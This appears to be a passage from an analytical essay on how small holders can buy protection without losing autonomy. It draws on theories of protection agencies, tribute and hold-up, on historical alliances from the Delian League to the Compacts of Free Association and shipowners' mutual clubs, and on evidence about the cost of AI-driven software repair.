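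The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* suggests another advantage of size, since an agency can settle disputes between its own clients more cheaply than disputes with another agency's clients. If people quarrel at random, an agency with 90% of the population can settle nine in ten of a client's disputes this way, while an agency with 10% can settle only one in ten.

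Once a protection agency dominates, competition no longer limits its prices or maintains the quality of its service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nozick offers no substitute for competition, since the minimal state he describes has no elections or legislature.

### Whether agencies that share a court would collude

Protection agencies can share a court without becoming a monopoly. Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, compares them to telephone companies that connect their networks so their customers can call one another. The companies still compete on price and service, and none can charge monopoly prices.

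David Friedman, who defends the idea of a society without government, thinks private protection agencies would usually avoid fighting because it is expensive. Two agencies whose clients often meet would choose an arbitrator in advance, since an agency that refused would have to pay for constant battles and charge its clients more. Pacific Standard's *Imagine There's No Law; It's Easy If You Try* reports that Friedman imagines nearly everyone as a customer of one of many such firms. Two or three agencies might conspire to rule, but with 10,000, Friedman argues in a passage quoted by Econlib, customers of any group that started acting like a government would hire someone else to protect them from it. But he also accepts that the scruples of the armed men themselves ultimately prevent a coup.

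In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), Cowen doubts that private protection agencies could keep the peace without also gaining the power to fix prices. The agencies have to join together to shun or fight any agency that refuses arbitration, and they could do the same to a newcomer that charges less. Few people would join the newcomer, because its clients would have no peaceful way to settle disputes with other agencies' clients. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen adds that a state could re-emerge from such a network. In *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999), Cowen and Daniel Sutter extend the argument to whole societies. They argue that people who cooperate well enough to do without a government can also form cartels.

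Bryan Caplan was on Friedman's side, but his *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) called this a major contribution, because earlier critics had predicted collusion without explaining how it would come about. Caplan and Edward Stringham later answered it in *Networks, Law and the Paradox of Cooperation*, arguing that some agreements enforce themselves and that price-fixing isn't one of them.

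Suppose ten agencies of equal size use the same court. An agency that left would have to fight the other nine over every dispute, so each one stays without anyone forcing it to. Now suppose all ten agree to charge $2,000 for protection that costs them $1,000. An agency that secretly charges $1,800 gains customers and makes more money. The price agreement will collapse unless the others punish the cheat.

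Cowen's worry therefore depends on how easily the members can expel one another. If they expelled a small price-cutter, the other agencies might face a few extra fights, while the price-cutter might lose most of its clients. Payment cards give Cowen some support. In 2001, an American court ruled that Visa and Mastercard had broken antitrust law by forbidding their member banks to issue certain rival cards. It took a court backed by a government to stop the networks from using their rules to exclude competitors.

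Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agrees with Friedman that outlaw agencies would lose customers and with Caplan that there is room for optimism about networks, but still considers collusion a serious concern and proposes private law with antitrust regulation. Regulation would probably help, but a regulator strong enough to discipline the agencies would also have to be restrained.

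### Tribute, protection rent and rackets

Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, studied protection as a business in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958). He used "tribute" for what a protector collects beyond the cost of protecting its clients, and "protection rent" for the extra profit a client makes because its competitors pay more for protection.

Suppose two merchants sell pepper at the same price and have the same costs, except that one pays $5 a sack for protection and the other pays $12. The first earns $7 a sack in protection rent. If protecting that merchant's pepper costs $3 a sack, the protector collects $2 a sack in tribute. A small holder can therefore prosper while paying tribute if its competitors pay more for protection.

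Lane expected the charge to depend on who controls the protector. Customers who own their protector want its costs and its tribute to be low. A king who keeps the surplus has a reason to run a cheap army but not to lower taxes. Officers and officials who run the protector for themselves will want high salaries as well as tribute, and their customers pay for both. This favors pools owned by their members, although the members still have to watch the people they hire.

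Charles Tilly used Lane's ideas in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, an essay on how European states formed. He defines a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it, and a legitimate protector as someone who sells protection from a danger they have little control over. By this standard, many European rulers were at least partly racketeers, because they taxed their subjects to fight wars they had helped start. Tilly thinks the comparison to racketeering fits the last few centuries of European history better than the idea of a social contract or an open market in protection.

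A client can apply the same test by asking how much of the threat would remain if the protector disappeared. Hackers would still attack a computer network if the company monitoring it disappeared. A great power that puts a base in a small country may deter one enemy but attract another, so the small country may need protection partly because of its protector's conflicts.

The comparison with organized crime leaves out that a protector can be harder to resist than a gang if people see it as legitimate. Nozick thought an agency that openly plundered people would have a harder time than a state, because citizens who believe they owe a government obedience will willingly pay its taxes and fight its wars.

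Clients can restrain a protector more easily when it needs something from them. Tilly explains that some rulers accepted limits because they needed money and soldiers from their subjects. When the subjects resisted, rulers conceded rights, assemblies and courts of appeal. Many newer states got their weapons and military training from abroad, so their rulers had less need to bargain with the population.

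### What armed competition leaves for the people protected

In *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2006), Konrad and Skaperdas model what happens when protectors compete by force rather than on price.

Without any organized protection, each person either farms or robs farmers. A farmer who spends a share x of the day guarding food grows 1 − x units and keeps a share x of them. The farmer ends up with

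x(1 − x)

Farmers keep the most when x is one half, so they spend half the day on guard, grow half a unit and keep a quarter. Bandits take the other quarter. People switch occupations until farming and robbery pay the same, which leaves 50 farmers and 50 bandits. Total output is 25 units.

Villagers could do better by guarding together. If each gives a share z of the day to a common watch, each gets as much protection as from √z of a day spent guarding alone. For example, if everyone gives a quarter of the day, each is protected as well as by half a day of guarding alone. If each villager also spent an eighth of the day guarding their own food, each would end up with 0.39 units.

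However, the villagers free-ride, because in a village of ten, a villager who does an extra hour on watch gets only a tenth of the benefit. If everyone keeps watch only as much as is individually worthwhile, each spends 0.25% of the day on it and ends up with 0.27 units, barely more than with no watch at all.

A single ruler gets around free-riding by hiring full-time guards. With 20 guards and 80 farmers, banditry disappears and output rises to 40 units. But the farmers gain nothing. The guards can also take food from the farmers, who still spend half the day protecting it, now from the ruler, and still keep a quarter of a unit. The guards earn the same amount, because otherwise they would go back to farming. The ruler has 15 units left. (These figures leave out the elite troops who control the guards, which the full model includes.)

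That profit attracts rivals, so each lord now needs warriors to hold territory as well as guards to stop bandits. New lords keep appearing until being a lord pays about as well as being a farmer. By then, about half the population is guarding, fighting or ruling, and output has fallen back to about 25 units. The lords spend what was the single ruler's profit on fighting each other, and none of it has reached the farmers.

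| Arrangement | Farmers per 100 people | Total output | Each farmer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No organized protection | 50 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Villages of ten, voluntary watch | 52 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Villages where everyone contributes fully | 63 | 39 | 0.39 |
| One ruler | 80 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Rival lords | About 50 | About 25 | 0.25 |
| One ruler who takes food more easily than bandits do | 90 | 30 | 0.15 |

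The last row comes from another of their examples, in which a farmer who spends a share x of the day guarding can protect only a share x² of the crop from the ruler. Farmers then spend two-thirds of the day guarding and grow much less. The ruler gets 15.2 units, hardly more than before, even though each farmer keeps only 0.15.

Both sides could gain if the ruler were able to make a binding promise. Suppose the ruler guaranteed each farmer a quarter of a unit and the farmers stopped guarding their food. With 50 farmers working all day and 50 guards, output would be 50 units and the ruler would have 25 left, so the ruler could leave the farmers more. But the guards could take everything once the farmers stopped resisting. Konrad and Skaperdas assume that nobody would believe the promise, because only relative strength determines what each side gets.

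Konrad and Skaperdas also assume that farmers can't leave. If farmers could move freely, a lord who left them 0.26 units would attract farmers from a lord who left them 0.25, and competition between lords would start to help farmers. They recognize that places often compete this way today, by offering lower taxes or better services, but argue that such competition was rare for most of history, when many peasants were tied to the land.

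Self-governing villages do badly in the model once there are lords nearby, because a village has to match the lords' military effort to keep its land. In the example with two lords, each villager spends half the day on war and ends up worse off than a lord's subject. Konrad and Skaperdas found no case in which such a village survives in the long run, but they don't rule one out and mention the city-states of Greece and Italy as possible exceptions. Everyone in the model is equally productive, so it can't represent a city like Venice, which was rich enough to hire its soldiers.

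### Raising the price after the client depends on it

A protector can also be fair at first and change its terms later. *State Building in Historical Perspective* (Boix, 2014) raises this objection to theories that explain the state as a contract between ruler and subjects, since a ruler with a monopoly on force has little reason to keep the bargain. Economists call the commercial version hold-up, which in protection means that a protector raises its demands once the protected party depends on it.

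The owner of $5 million in the running example would pay 20.5% of its holdings a year to defend itself, but only 1.5% in a shared defense, saving 19 percentage points, or $950,000 a year. If it buys protection from a company whose costs are also 1.5%, and no other company offers protection, the seller can charge almost 20.5% before the client would do better by defending itself.

The client's assets earn only 5%, so it can't pay more than that for long. A protector that expects to stay in business for decades may therefore charge only about 5%, which would take all of the client's income but leave it owning its assets. A protector that expects to lose its position soon has more reason to charge above 5% and use up those assets.

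If the client can switch cheaply, a competitor limits how much the protector can charge. Suppose another company offers the same protection for $75,000 a year, and switching costs $50,000 once. At 5% interest, the switching cost is equivalent to $2,500 a year, so the client should leave if its present protector charges more than $77,500 a year.

| The client's best alternative | Most the protector can charge per year | Share of holdings |
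|---|---|---|
| Defend itself | $1,025,000 | 20.5% |
| Switch, at a one-time cost of $1 million | $125,000 | 2.5% |
| Switch, at a one-time cost of $50,000 | $77,500 | 1.55% |

The lower limits hold only if the client expects the competitor to keep its price. A new protector might also offer a low price and raise it once the client has moved. Comparing first-year prices is therefore a poor way to choose a protector when leaving is expensive.

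Larger clients have less to fear. An owner of $50 million can defend itself for 2.5% a year, so even a protector with no competitors can't charge it more, as long as the owner keeps its own defense ready. If the owner disbands its security team and rebuilding the team would cost $10 million, the limit rises by $500,000 a year, from 2.5% to 3.5%.

### Signs that a protector is gaining control

A client can look for signs of hold-up before the protector raises its price. These signs come from theory rather than from a count of protectors that turned on their clients, and one sign alone may mean little. For example, a café that hires a guard has no guards of its own, but it can sue the guard company and hire a different one next month.

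One sign that a protector may take over is that the client's payments are replacing its own forces, as happened when members of the Delian League paid Athens instead of supplying ships. A client can gauge the risk by estimating how long it would take to defend itself again and what that would cost. Paying an outsider is riskier for a state that dissolves an army with experienced officers than for a firm that could never have afforded its own security team. The firm gives up nothing it could fall back on, while the state can't quickly replace its officers with the money it saves.

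Leaving a protector may also become more expensive each year. Contracts get longer, equipment works only with the protector's systems, and the client's staff forget how to operate anything else. In the running example, every extra $1 million in switching costs lets the protector charge another $50,000 a year. A client can track this by asking a competitor each year for a quote that includes the cost of the move. For a small state, such a quote would miss what may be the main obstacle, foreign troops who refuse to leave.

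It is also a bad sign if the protector judges its own disputes with the client. Skaperdas gives the example of Brinks, which transports cash and valuables. If Brinks and its employees couldn't be sued or jailed, only social norms would stop them from extorting customers. A contract can send disputes to an independent tribunal, and *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes* (Caplan and Stringham, 2010) questions whether the state needs to provide the judges at all. But somebody still has to enforce the ruling. The police and courts can usually do this for a firm that wins a case against its security company, but a small state that wins one against a great power may have no way to collect.

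The most serious warning sign is that no other protector could replace the current one. A company or friendly state is an alternative only if it is willing to serve the client, strong enough to face the current protector, and able to arrive before an attacker does. A client with several sellers to choose from may still have only one protector available if the sellers all depend on the same supplier, as could happen with AI used for defense, or belong to a network that punishes members for taking one another's clients.

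## Setting terms that keep holdings and autonomy

A client can guard against many of these dangers before it depends on a protector, because the agreement's terms affect how much the protector can demand later. The main choices are what the members pool, who commands, what each member contributes, how they vote, who judges disputes and how a member leaves.

### The choices in order

Members can pool information, losses, forces or money. They give up the least control by sharing information, as the universities in OmniSOC do. Members who pool losses compensate whichever of them suffers one. Each keeps control of its own property, but the arrangement doesn't stop an attack. Members who pool forces lend soldiers or ships to a common commander and can, in principle, call them home. Pooling money is the riskiest for their autonomy, because whoever spends it usually ends up controlling the forces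 it buys.

Members can pay more than one protector. Coyne and Goodman (2020), in *Polycentric Defense*, argue for many overlapping defenders, so that the whole system doesn't fail when one defender does and no defender has enough power to threaten the people it protects. In the running example, twenty owners with $5 million each could pay for two complete defenses instead of one. Each owner's bill would double from $75,000 to $150,000 a year, or 3% of its holdings, which still leaves a return of 2%. But many of Coyne and Goodman's examples involve small attacks, such as the hijacking of Flight 93 on September 11, 2001, when passengers fought the hijackers. These examples provide little evidence about defense against an enemy that the members can beat only by combining.

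The choice of commander depends on how the members vote. Suppose each member agrees with a proposal nine times out of ten, independently of the others. Seven members will all agree 48% of the time. Forty members, about as many as the Swabian League had, will all agree 1.5% of the time. A simple majority of seven would approve the same proposal more than 99% of the time, but it could commit the other members' money and soldiers against their will. A reasonable compromise is to require unanimity for starting a war or raising contributions and let a commander decide the rest.

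Members' contributions to the common defense need a formula to set them and a ceiling to limit them. The ceiling matters most when the protector has no rival to keep its price down. But a ceiling may leave the pool short in an emergency, so members need a quick way to approve larger contributions.

A ceiling doesn't help much if the protector decides what it means, so the agreement should send disputes to a judge whom neither side controls. It should also let a member leave after a notice period long enough to arrange other protection. If leaving is too easy, though, members will quit whenever they have to help another member. A fee that covers a departing member's share of existing commitments discourages this without trapping anyone.

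### The Delian League

In 478 BC, after the Greeks had defeated a Persian invasion, Athens and many islands and coastal cities formed an alliance to keep fighting Persia. Historians call it the Delian League because it met and kept its treasury on the island of Delos. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the members began as independent allies who followed the decisions of a common congress. But Athens decided which cities would send ships and which would pay, and Athenian officials collected the money.

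The first assessment came to 460 talents. A talent was 6,000 drachmas, enough to pay a warship's crew of 200 for a month at a drachma a day each. The members' money could therefore have kept about 75 ships at sea for half the year.

Most of the cities that had sent ships came to prefer paying, because it let their men stay at home. Athens used the money to enlarge its own navy. Members that rebelled lacked the equipment and experience to fight. Naxos was the first to leave, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides reports that Thasos then rebelled in a dispute with Athens over markets and a mine. Athens beat it at sea and eventually took the mine and the rest of its fleet.

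Members of the Delian League lost much of their autonomy long before the price of protection rose. *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire* (Lambert 2017) finds that the average tribute in 431 BC was not much higher than in 478 BC. By 431, the League's treasury had been moved to Athens, and Athens had kept the League going after the fighting with Persia stopped. Only Chios and Lesbos still supplied ships.

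An inscription that probably dates from 446 shows what membership had come to involve for Chalkis, a city that had just rebelled. Its citizens had to swear to obey the Athenian people. Athens promised not to exile or execute them without a trial unless the Athenian people approved it, and the promise lasted only while Chalkis obeyed. Cases that could end in exile, death or loss of civic rights went on appeal to an Athenian court.

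Athens made its big increase in 425, during a war with Sparta, raising the total assessment to probably 1,460 talents or more. Chalkis went from 3 talents to 10. No city could pay less than before unless its land was too poor, and there was no maximum. Athens probably never collected the full amount, since the list had about twice as many cities as are known to have paid in any year. Still, for the half century before the increase, a member that looked only at what it paid would have seen little wrong.

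Some members that kept their ships were also defeated. Mytilene, the leading city on Lesbos, rebelled in 428 BC. Athens seized the ten Mytilenean ships serving with its fleet and blockaded the city, which surrendered before a Spartan fleet could reach it. Athens then took its remaining ships and divided most of the island's land among Athenians.

In a speech that Thucydides gives them, Mytilene's envoys tell the Spartans that the allies had too many voting members to unite against Athens, and that Athens had used the stronger allies to subdue the weaker ones first. The envoys had a reason to make Athens look bad because they wanted Spartan help, but the size of the fleets supports their account. Athens had as many as 250 ships in service in a single summer, which no ally could match alone. The allies' switch from supplying ships to paying money did the most harm because it removed their chance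 of resisting together.

### Swiss cantons and Dutch provinces

The Swiss Confederation began as a pact between three Alpine communities, Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden. In a charter dated 1291, each promised to help the others at its own expense, and all three refused to accept judges from outside. If two members quarreled, the wisest of the confederates would settle the dispute, and the others would act against whichever side rejected the ruling.

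By 1513, the Confederation had 13 members, called cantons. Each kept its own government, taxes and militia. The cantons sent envoys to an assembly, the Diet, which could usually bind a canton only with its consent. Since each canton kept its own soldiers and money, none could build up a common force and turn it on the rest, as Athens had done. The mountains also helped, as did foreign kings who wanted to hire Swiss soldiers and had little reason to conquer the cantons.

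The Swiss cantons fought three religious wars among themselves between 1531 and 1712, and the Confederation survived them all. But it had trouble getting its members to fight together. In 1647 they agreed on a common force of up to 36,000 men, but several Catholic cantons later withdrew. When France invaded in 1798, Bern got little help from the others and fell in March.

The Dutch tied themselves together more closely in 1579, when several provinces and cities of the Low Countries signed the Union of Utrecht during a revolt against Spain. They agreed to act as a single province toward outsiders, while each kept its own laws and privileges. War, peace and new common taxes required every member's consent, but a majority could decide most other matters. The treaty had no exit clause because the members joined forever.

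Seven provinces went on to form the Dutch Republic. Each had one vote in the republic's assembly, the States General, although Holland paid about 58% of the common budget and Overijssel less than 4%. The treaty had called for uniform taxes, but in practice each province owed a fixed quota and raised the money however it liked. Each also paid particular regiments directly, and these usually served under a common commander.

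Because of the quotas, the small provinces knew how much they would have to pay, and the vote gave them a veto over war. Paying the regiments directly mattered most to Holland, because it could threaten to stop. But the union couldn't protect all its members. Ghent and Antwerp had both signed, and Spain recaptured them by 1585.

### The Compacts of Free Association

The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau are Pacific countries with no armed forces and a combined population of about 200,000. The United States administered them after the Second World War. They now govern themselves under agreements called Compacts of Free Association, which took effect in 1986 for the Marshall Islands and Micronesia and in 1994 for Palau.

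The United States has to defend all three countries. In return, it may build military bases there, keep other countries' forces out and block any local policy that it considers inconsistent with its duty to defend the islands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress* (2024). The islanders may live and work in the United States and join its armed forces.

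In 2024, the United States renewed its financial support for fiscal years 2024 to 2043. The Congressional Research Service's *The Compacts of Free Association* (2025) gives the totals, and the last column shows each total divided by population and by twenty years.

| | Support over 20 years | Average per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Micronesia | $3.3 billion | About $1,700 |
| Marshall Islands | $2.3 billion | About $1,400 |
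| Palau | $0.9 billion | About $2,000 |

Another $634 million pays for postal services in the three countries.

The money runs out on a set date, even though most of the defense terms have no end date. American base rights on Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, last until 2066, and the United States can extend them by another 20 years. The islands therefore have to renegotiate a large part of their income with a country that already has most of what it wants from them. In 2023, this money reportedly made up 20% to 30% of government revenue in the Marshall Islands and Palau.

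Even a delay in funding can hurt. Palau agreed on new funding with the United States in 2010, but Congress didn't authorize all of it until fiscal year 2018. The latest renewal became law more than five months after the previous support for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands expired, though temporary measures provided some money in between.

The United States also helps decide how the islands spend the money. Under the US Congress' *Compact of Free Association Amendments Act of 2024*, American officials hold three of the five seats, including the chair, on the committee that votes on and oversees Micronesia's grants. The same law gives the islands some security, because a US president can't change or end a Compact until Congress passes an act approving it.

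The islands have fared badly in disputes that the United States decided. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and the Marshall Islands claims about $3 billion in uncompensated damage. In 2004, the US government found that it had no legal duty to pay more. But when the financial terms came up for renewal, the Marshall Islands secured a $700 million trust fund, which its government says will help people affected by the tests. An end date for financial terms exposes a small holder to pressure but also gives it a chance to bargain.

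Local politics still limits what the United States can get. Palau's constitution banned nuclear weapons unless 75% of voters approved, and the resulting dispute helped delay its Compact for eight years. In 2023, its Senate passed a resolution rejecting a permanent American missile defense battery. The Compacts have probably preserved self-government because the United States wants only a few things from the islands, nearly all of them military. That self-government would face a harder test if one of the three countries wanted to let Chinese warships use its ports.

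### Shipowners' mutual clubs

Shipowners pool losses through protection and indemnity clubs, which are insurers they own jointly. The clubs cover what their members owe to others after an oil spill, an injury or a wreck. Those in the International Group insure about 90% of the world's oceangoing tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). Each club pays small claims itself and shares large ones with the rest. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27* lists the layers of cover for that year.

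| Part of a single claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs together |
| $100 million to $750 million | Reinsurers, first layer |
| $750 million to $1.5 billion | Reinsurers, second layer |
| $1.5 billion to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers, third layer |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further $1 billion of cover that the clubs buy jointly |

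For a $500 million oil spill, the owner's club would pay $10 million, the clubs together would pay $90 million and the reinsurers would pay $400 million. According to UK P&I Club's *Circular 22.25*, the top of the third layer rose this year from $2.1 billion to $2.35 billion, which is where the last $1 billion of cover now starts.

Members pay for the group's reinsurance by the size and type of their ships. The rates in Steamship Mutual's *Circular No. L.471* are about 58 cents per gross ton for dry cargo ships and $3.15 for passenger ships. The owner of a 50,000-ton dry cargo ship pays about $29,000 a year for access to billions of dollars of cover, on top of what the owner's own club charges. The rates depend on each ship type's claims record. This year the rate for container ships rose 15%, while the rate for dry cargo ships fell 5%.

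Making each club pay the first $10 million of a claim does the most to discourage clubs from passing bad risks to the pool. The Swedish Club's *Reinsurance* explains that the club pays this part of any member's claim out of its own funds, although it reinsures some of the risk. Each club therefore has a reason to turn away careless owners before their claims cost the rest of the pool money.

A club can demand safety inspections, but it doesn't own the ships or decide where they sail. A member that dislikes its club can move to another, but the clubs limit how far the new club may initially undercut the old one's price. European competition authorities have examined this rule several times. It resembles the collusion Cowen feared among protection agencies that share a court, except that a government is watching the clubs.

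The clubs do not protect ships from seizure, and their standard cover excludes most war risks. They can pool losses peacefully because courts enforce their contracts and navies patrol the main sea routes. A town could insure its buildings the same way, but a payout would not replace lost independence.

### How the five arrangements compare

| | What members kept | What they gave up | How long it lasted | How it ended or changed |
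|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delian League | Local government at first | Ships, money, and later the final say in serious trials | 74 years | Became an Athenian empire, which Sparta broke up in 404 BC |
| Swiss Confederation | Government, taxes and militias | A promise to help and to accept arbitration | About 500 years | France conquered it in 1798, and a federal state followed in 1848 |
| Union of Utrecht | Laws, taxes and control over paying regiments | Separate foreign policy and the right to leave | 216 years | Fell to a French invasion and a revolution in 1795 |
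| Compacts of Free Association | Domestic government and UN seats | Military access and a veto over security policy | 40 years so far | The United States renewed its financial support in 2024 |
| Shipowners' clubs | Ships and the business decisions about them | Yearly payments and some freedom to shop around | More than 150 years so far | Joint cover has grown into the billions |

How long an alliance lasts is only a rough measure of its success. The Delian League kept Persia out of the Aegean for decades, and a member that cared only about Persia might have been satisfied. The Swiss cantons ruled subject territories that had no vote in the Diet, so the Confederation protected its members' autonomy better than that of the people in those territories.

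### When the threat fades or grows

The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations begin as bargains made under military pressure. One side wants more territory or resources but can't or won't take them by force. The other gives up some independence because it fears an outside enemy or hopes to share in the gains. Spolaore gives the United States, Switzerland and Germany as examples of unions with military origins, and traces a similar idea to Machiavelli, who thought war unites republics and peace divides them. The theory is hard to test because almost every state, including many that never joined a federation, has had an enemy to fear.

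If Riker and Machiavelli are right, members should regain some autonomy when the threat fades. The Dutch did, though with a struggle. After Spain recognized the Republic's independence in 1648, the province of Holland wanted a cheaper army, and in 1650 it ordered some of the regiments on its payroll to disband. The army's commander, William II of Orange, arrested six of Holland's leaders and tried to seize Amsterdam. He died a few months later, and Holland left his office of stadtholder vacant for more than two decades.

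France invaded in 1672, and power moved back toward the center. The Dutch made William's son, William III, their commander. After the French withdrew, three provinces they had occupied got their seats back only on terms that gave William III control over appointments to local government.

Peace gives an alliance's members more freedom only if they can stop contributing. The Delian League became stricter as the Persian threat faded. Its members couldn't take back their ships, and Athens had come to rely on their money. In 430 BC, according to Thucydides, the Athenian leader Pericles compared the empire to a tyranny that may have been wrong to take but was dangerous to let go.

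Switzerland fits Riker's theory less neatly because the immediate danger came from within. Seven Catholic cantons formed a separate alliance in 1845, and the others defeated it in less than a month in 1847. Austria had supported the Catholic side, so there was also some outside threat. The constitution of 1848 created a federal government and banned political alliances between cantons, but left the cantons in charge of most local matters. It also prohibited a federal standing army and limited each canton to 300 permanent troops unless the federal government allowed more.

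A growing threat can also strengthen a small member's bargaining position. Competition with China made the United States keener to renew the Compacts, but it is also bringing more American forces to the islands. In 2025 the United States and Micronesia agreed to start planning military projects on the Micronesian island of Yap, reportedly worth over $2 billion, or about five times Micronesia's annual output. Micronesia may get better terms while the United States still needs its permission, but American forces will be harder to remove once the United States has spent that much on the island.

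Riker thought a federation's constitution was a poor guide to whether its members would keep their powers, and looked at political parties instead. If national leaders decide who wins local office, local governments will do what those leaders want, whatever the constitution allows. The three Dutch provinces had a similar problem after 1674, though without modern parties. They kept their formal rights, but William III influenced who exercised them.

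### Whether members need forces of their own

The cases conflict most on whether members should keep their own forces. The Delian League suggests that they should never give them up, and the Swiss and Dutch unions support that. But the three Pacific countries have governed themselves for decades without soldiers of their own, and Mytilene lost its independence despite having a fleet.

A small state's forces help it keep its autonomy only if they can change its protector's mind. Mytilene's fleet could not do this alone, though it might have alongside the fleets of a hundred other cities. A Swiss canton's militia was also small, but the other cantons had militias too, and no canton was as dominant as Athens. Keeping forces is therefore a better rule for members of a fairly equal alliance than for clients of a great power.

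Micronesia also has little money for defense. It has about 100,000 people and produces about $3,800 per person a year, after adjusting for local prices. If it spent the same share of its income on defense as Lithuania plans to spend in 2026, that would come to about $20 million. This might pay for a few patrol boats, which could catch illegal fishermen but couldn't remove an American base. Micronesia is better off relying on its vote at the United Nations, American law and China's desire to take America's place.

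These substitutes work only under certain conditions. A shipowner can rely on a court because a government will enforce its judgment, but Micronesia can rely on American law only while Congress and the president respect it. The Compacts have lasted just 40 years, during which the United States has had little reason to break them. They compare well with the Delian League, which had several failed rebellions in its first 40 years, but no Compact member has ever tried to leave.

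Letting members keep their own armies can also weaken the alliance, because they can hold those armies back, as most cantons did when France attacked Bern. A unified command would have handled that invasion better, but it might also have been more dangerous to the cantons in peacetime. Members who face an enemy at the border may reasonably accept that danger, but members who mainly fear their protector shouldn't.

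### A checklist for small holders

A small holder can use these checks before signing and repeat them every year.

1. **Pool only what the shared threat requires.** An early sign of trouble is a request for control over something unrelated to defense, such as local courts or the choice of officials.
2. **Keep a means of refusal that works against this particular protector.** It could be an army, a court, a rival protector or enough savings to manage alone for a while. The first sign of failure is often a convenient offer to take over work that members do for themselves, as when Delian allies began paying instead of sailing.
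3. **Put a ceiling on contributions, and make payments and concessions end together.** Watch for emergency charges with no end date, and for a protector that keeps its bases or access after its own payments stop.
4. **Require unanimity for a few major decisions and let a commander make the rest.** If too many decisions need everyone's consent, help will arrive late even in minor emergencies. If too few do, the same members will keep losing votes and paying for the results.
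5. **Choose a judge whom the protector doesn't control.** Trouble may start with a small case, when the protector ignores a ruling or insists on hearing an appeal itself.
6. **Make sure that a member can leave, and estimate the cost every year.** The treatment of the first member that tries to leave is the best evidence. When Athens forced Naxos back into the League, the other allies still had ships, and that was probably their best chance to object.
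7. **Review the agreement whenever the threat changes.** If the enemy disappears and the protector's budget and powers stay the same, the protector has probably found other uses for them. If the threat grows, members should settle new limits before the protector's troops arrive, while it still needs their consent.

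## Testing whether cheap AI defense lowers the minimum scale

A small holder that could afford to protect itself could be less careful about its terms with a protector. AI might make self-protection affordable by doing work that now takes a team of specialists. But cheaper security tools don't necessarily make adequate protection cheaper, because attackers can buy them too.

### How AI could change F and v

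AI could lower F, the fixed cost of security. It could also raise or lower v, the cost of protecting one more dollar. Or it could make a tool cheaper while attackers' use of the same technology increases how much protection everyone needs. If scanning a firm's software for flaws costs a tenth as much but the firm has to scan ten times as often, it spends the same amount on scanning.

The table applies some of these possibilities to the running example, in which holdings earn 5% a year.

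| | F | v | Survival threshold | Cost for $5 million | Cost for $50 million | Cost for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | 0.5% | $22.2 million | 20.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| F falls tenfold | $100,000 | 0.5% | $2.2 million | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.51% |
| F falls tenfold and v rises | $100,000 | 3% | $5 million | 5% | 3.2% | 3.01% |
| Only v rises | $1 million | 3% | $50 million | 23% | 5% | 3.1% |

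A tenfold fall in F cuts the survival threshold from $22 million to $2.2 million. If v also rises to 3%, the threshold is $5 million. v would have to reach about 4.5% to cancel the whole gain. But if v rises to 3% and F stays the same, the threshold more than doubles from the original $22 million.

When F falls and v rises, the effect on an owner depends on the size of its holdings. The lower F saves every owner $900,000 a year, while the higher v costs each one an extra 2.5% of its holdings, so only owners with less than $36 million pay less overall. An owner of $50 million pays more than before, but its disadvantage against an owner of $1 billion shrinks from 1.9 percentage points to 0.2. The minimum efficient scale also falls tenfold, because it depends on how large holdings must be before F is a small share of them.

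In the example, F is close to the salaries of the ten analysts needed for a round-the-clock watch. To cut F tenfold, AI would have to replace nine of them and run the watch with no analyst present for about three-quarters of the week.

### The price of repairing a flaw

Software repair provides the best evidence that AI can lower a fixed cost. Somebody has to find and fix a flaw only once, whether ten people or ten million use the program.

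DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of a contest, run by the US military research agency, for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in open-source programs. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

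DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but not every task was a repair. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the company that came second, counts any successful submission as a task, including a demonstration that a flaw exists or an assessment of somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired. That total includes seven teams doing the same work, so a realistic cost per repair is probably between the two figures. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems, but the finalists agreed to release them for anyone to use.

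The systems were also unreliable. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*, using the teams' code and the organizers' records. They found that two of the early leaders stopped working partway through and that a bug kept another system from submitting most of its repairs. A system that reliably applied fairly basic techniques would have finished in the top three. A firm that buys one of these systems because it has no engineers may not notice a crash that engineers could fix by restarting it.

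Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler AI tools on the planted flaws. Each correctly repaired about half, and together they cost $341 in AI use. Checking the repairs by hand took two person-weeks. At the $98,000 salary of the analysts in the running example, that work would cost about $3,800, eleven times as much as the AI.

More recent experiments confirm that attempting a repair is cheap. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), an experiment on programs with a built-in AI model, a repair cost between $0.07 and $10.11. *Vul4Py* (2026) compared ways of repairing 100 flaws in Python programs. Agents, which run the program and revise their repair until it passes the tests, cost 26 to 150 times as much as simply asking a model for a repair. But most of the agents had a budget of $3 per flaw, and only agents produced many repairs that passed.

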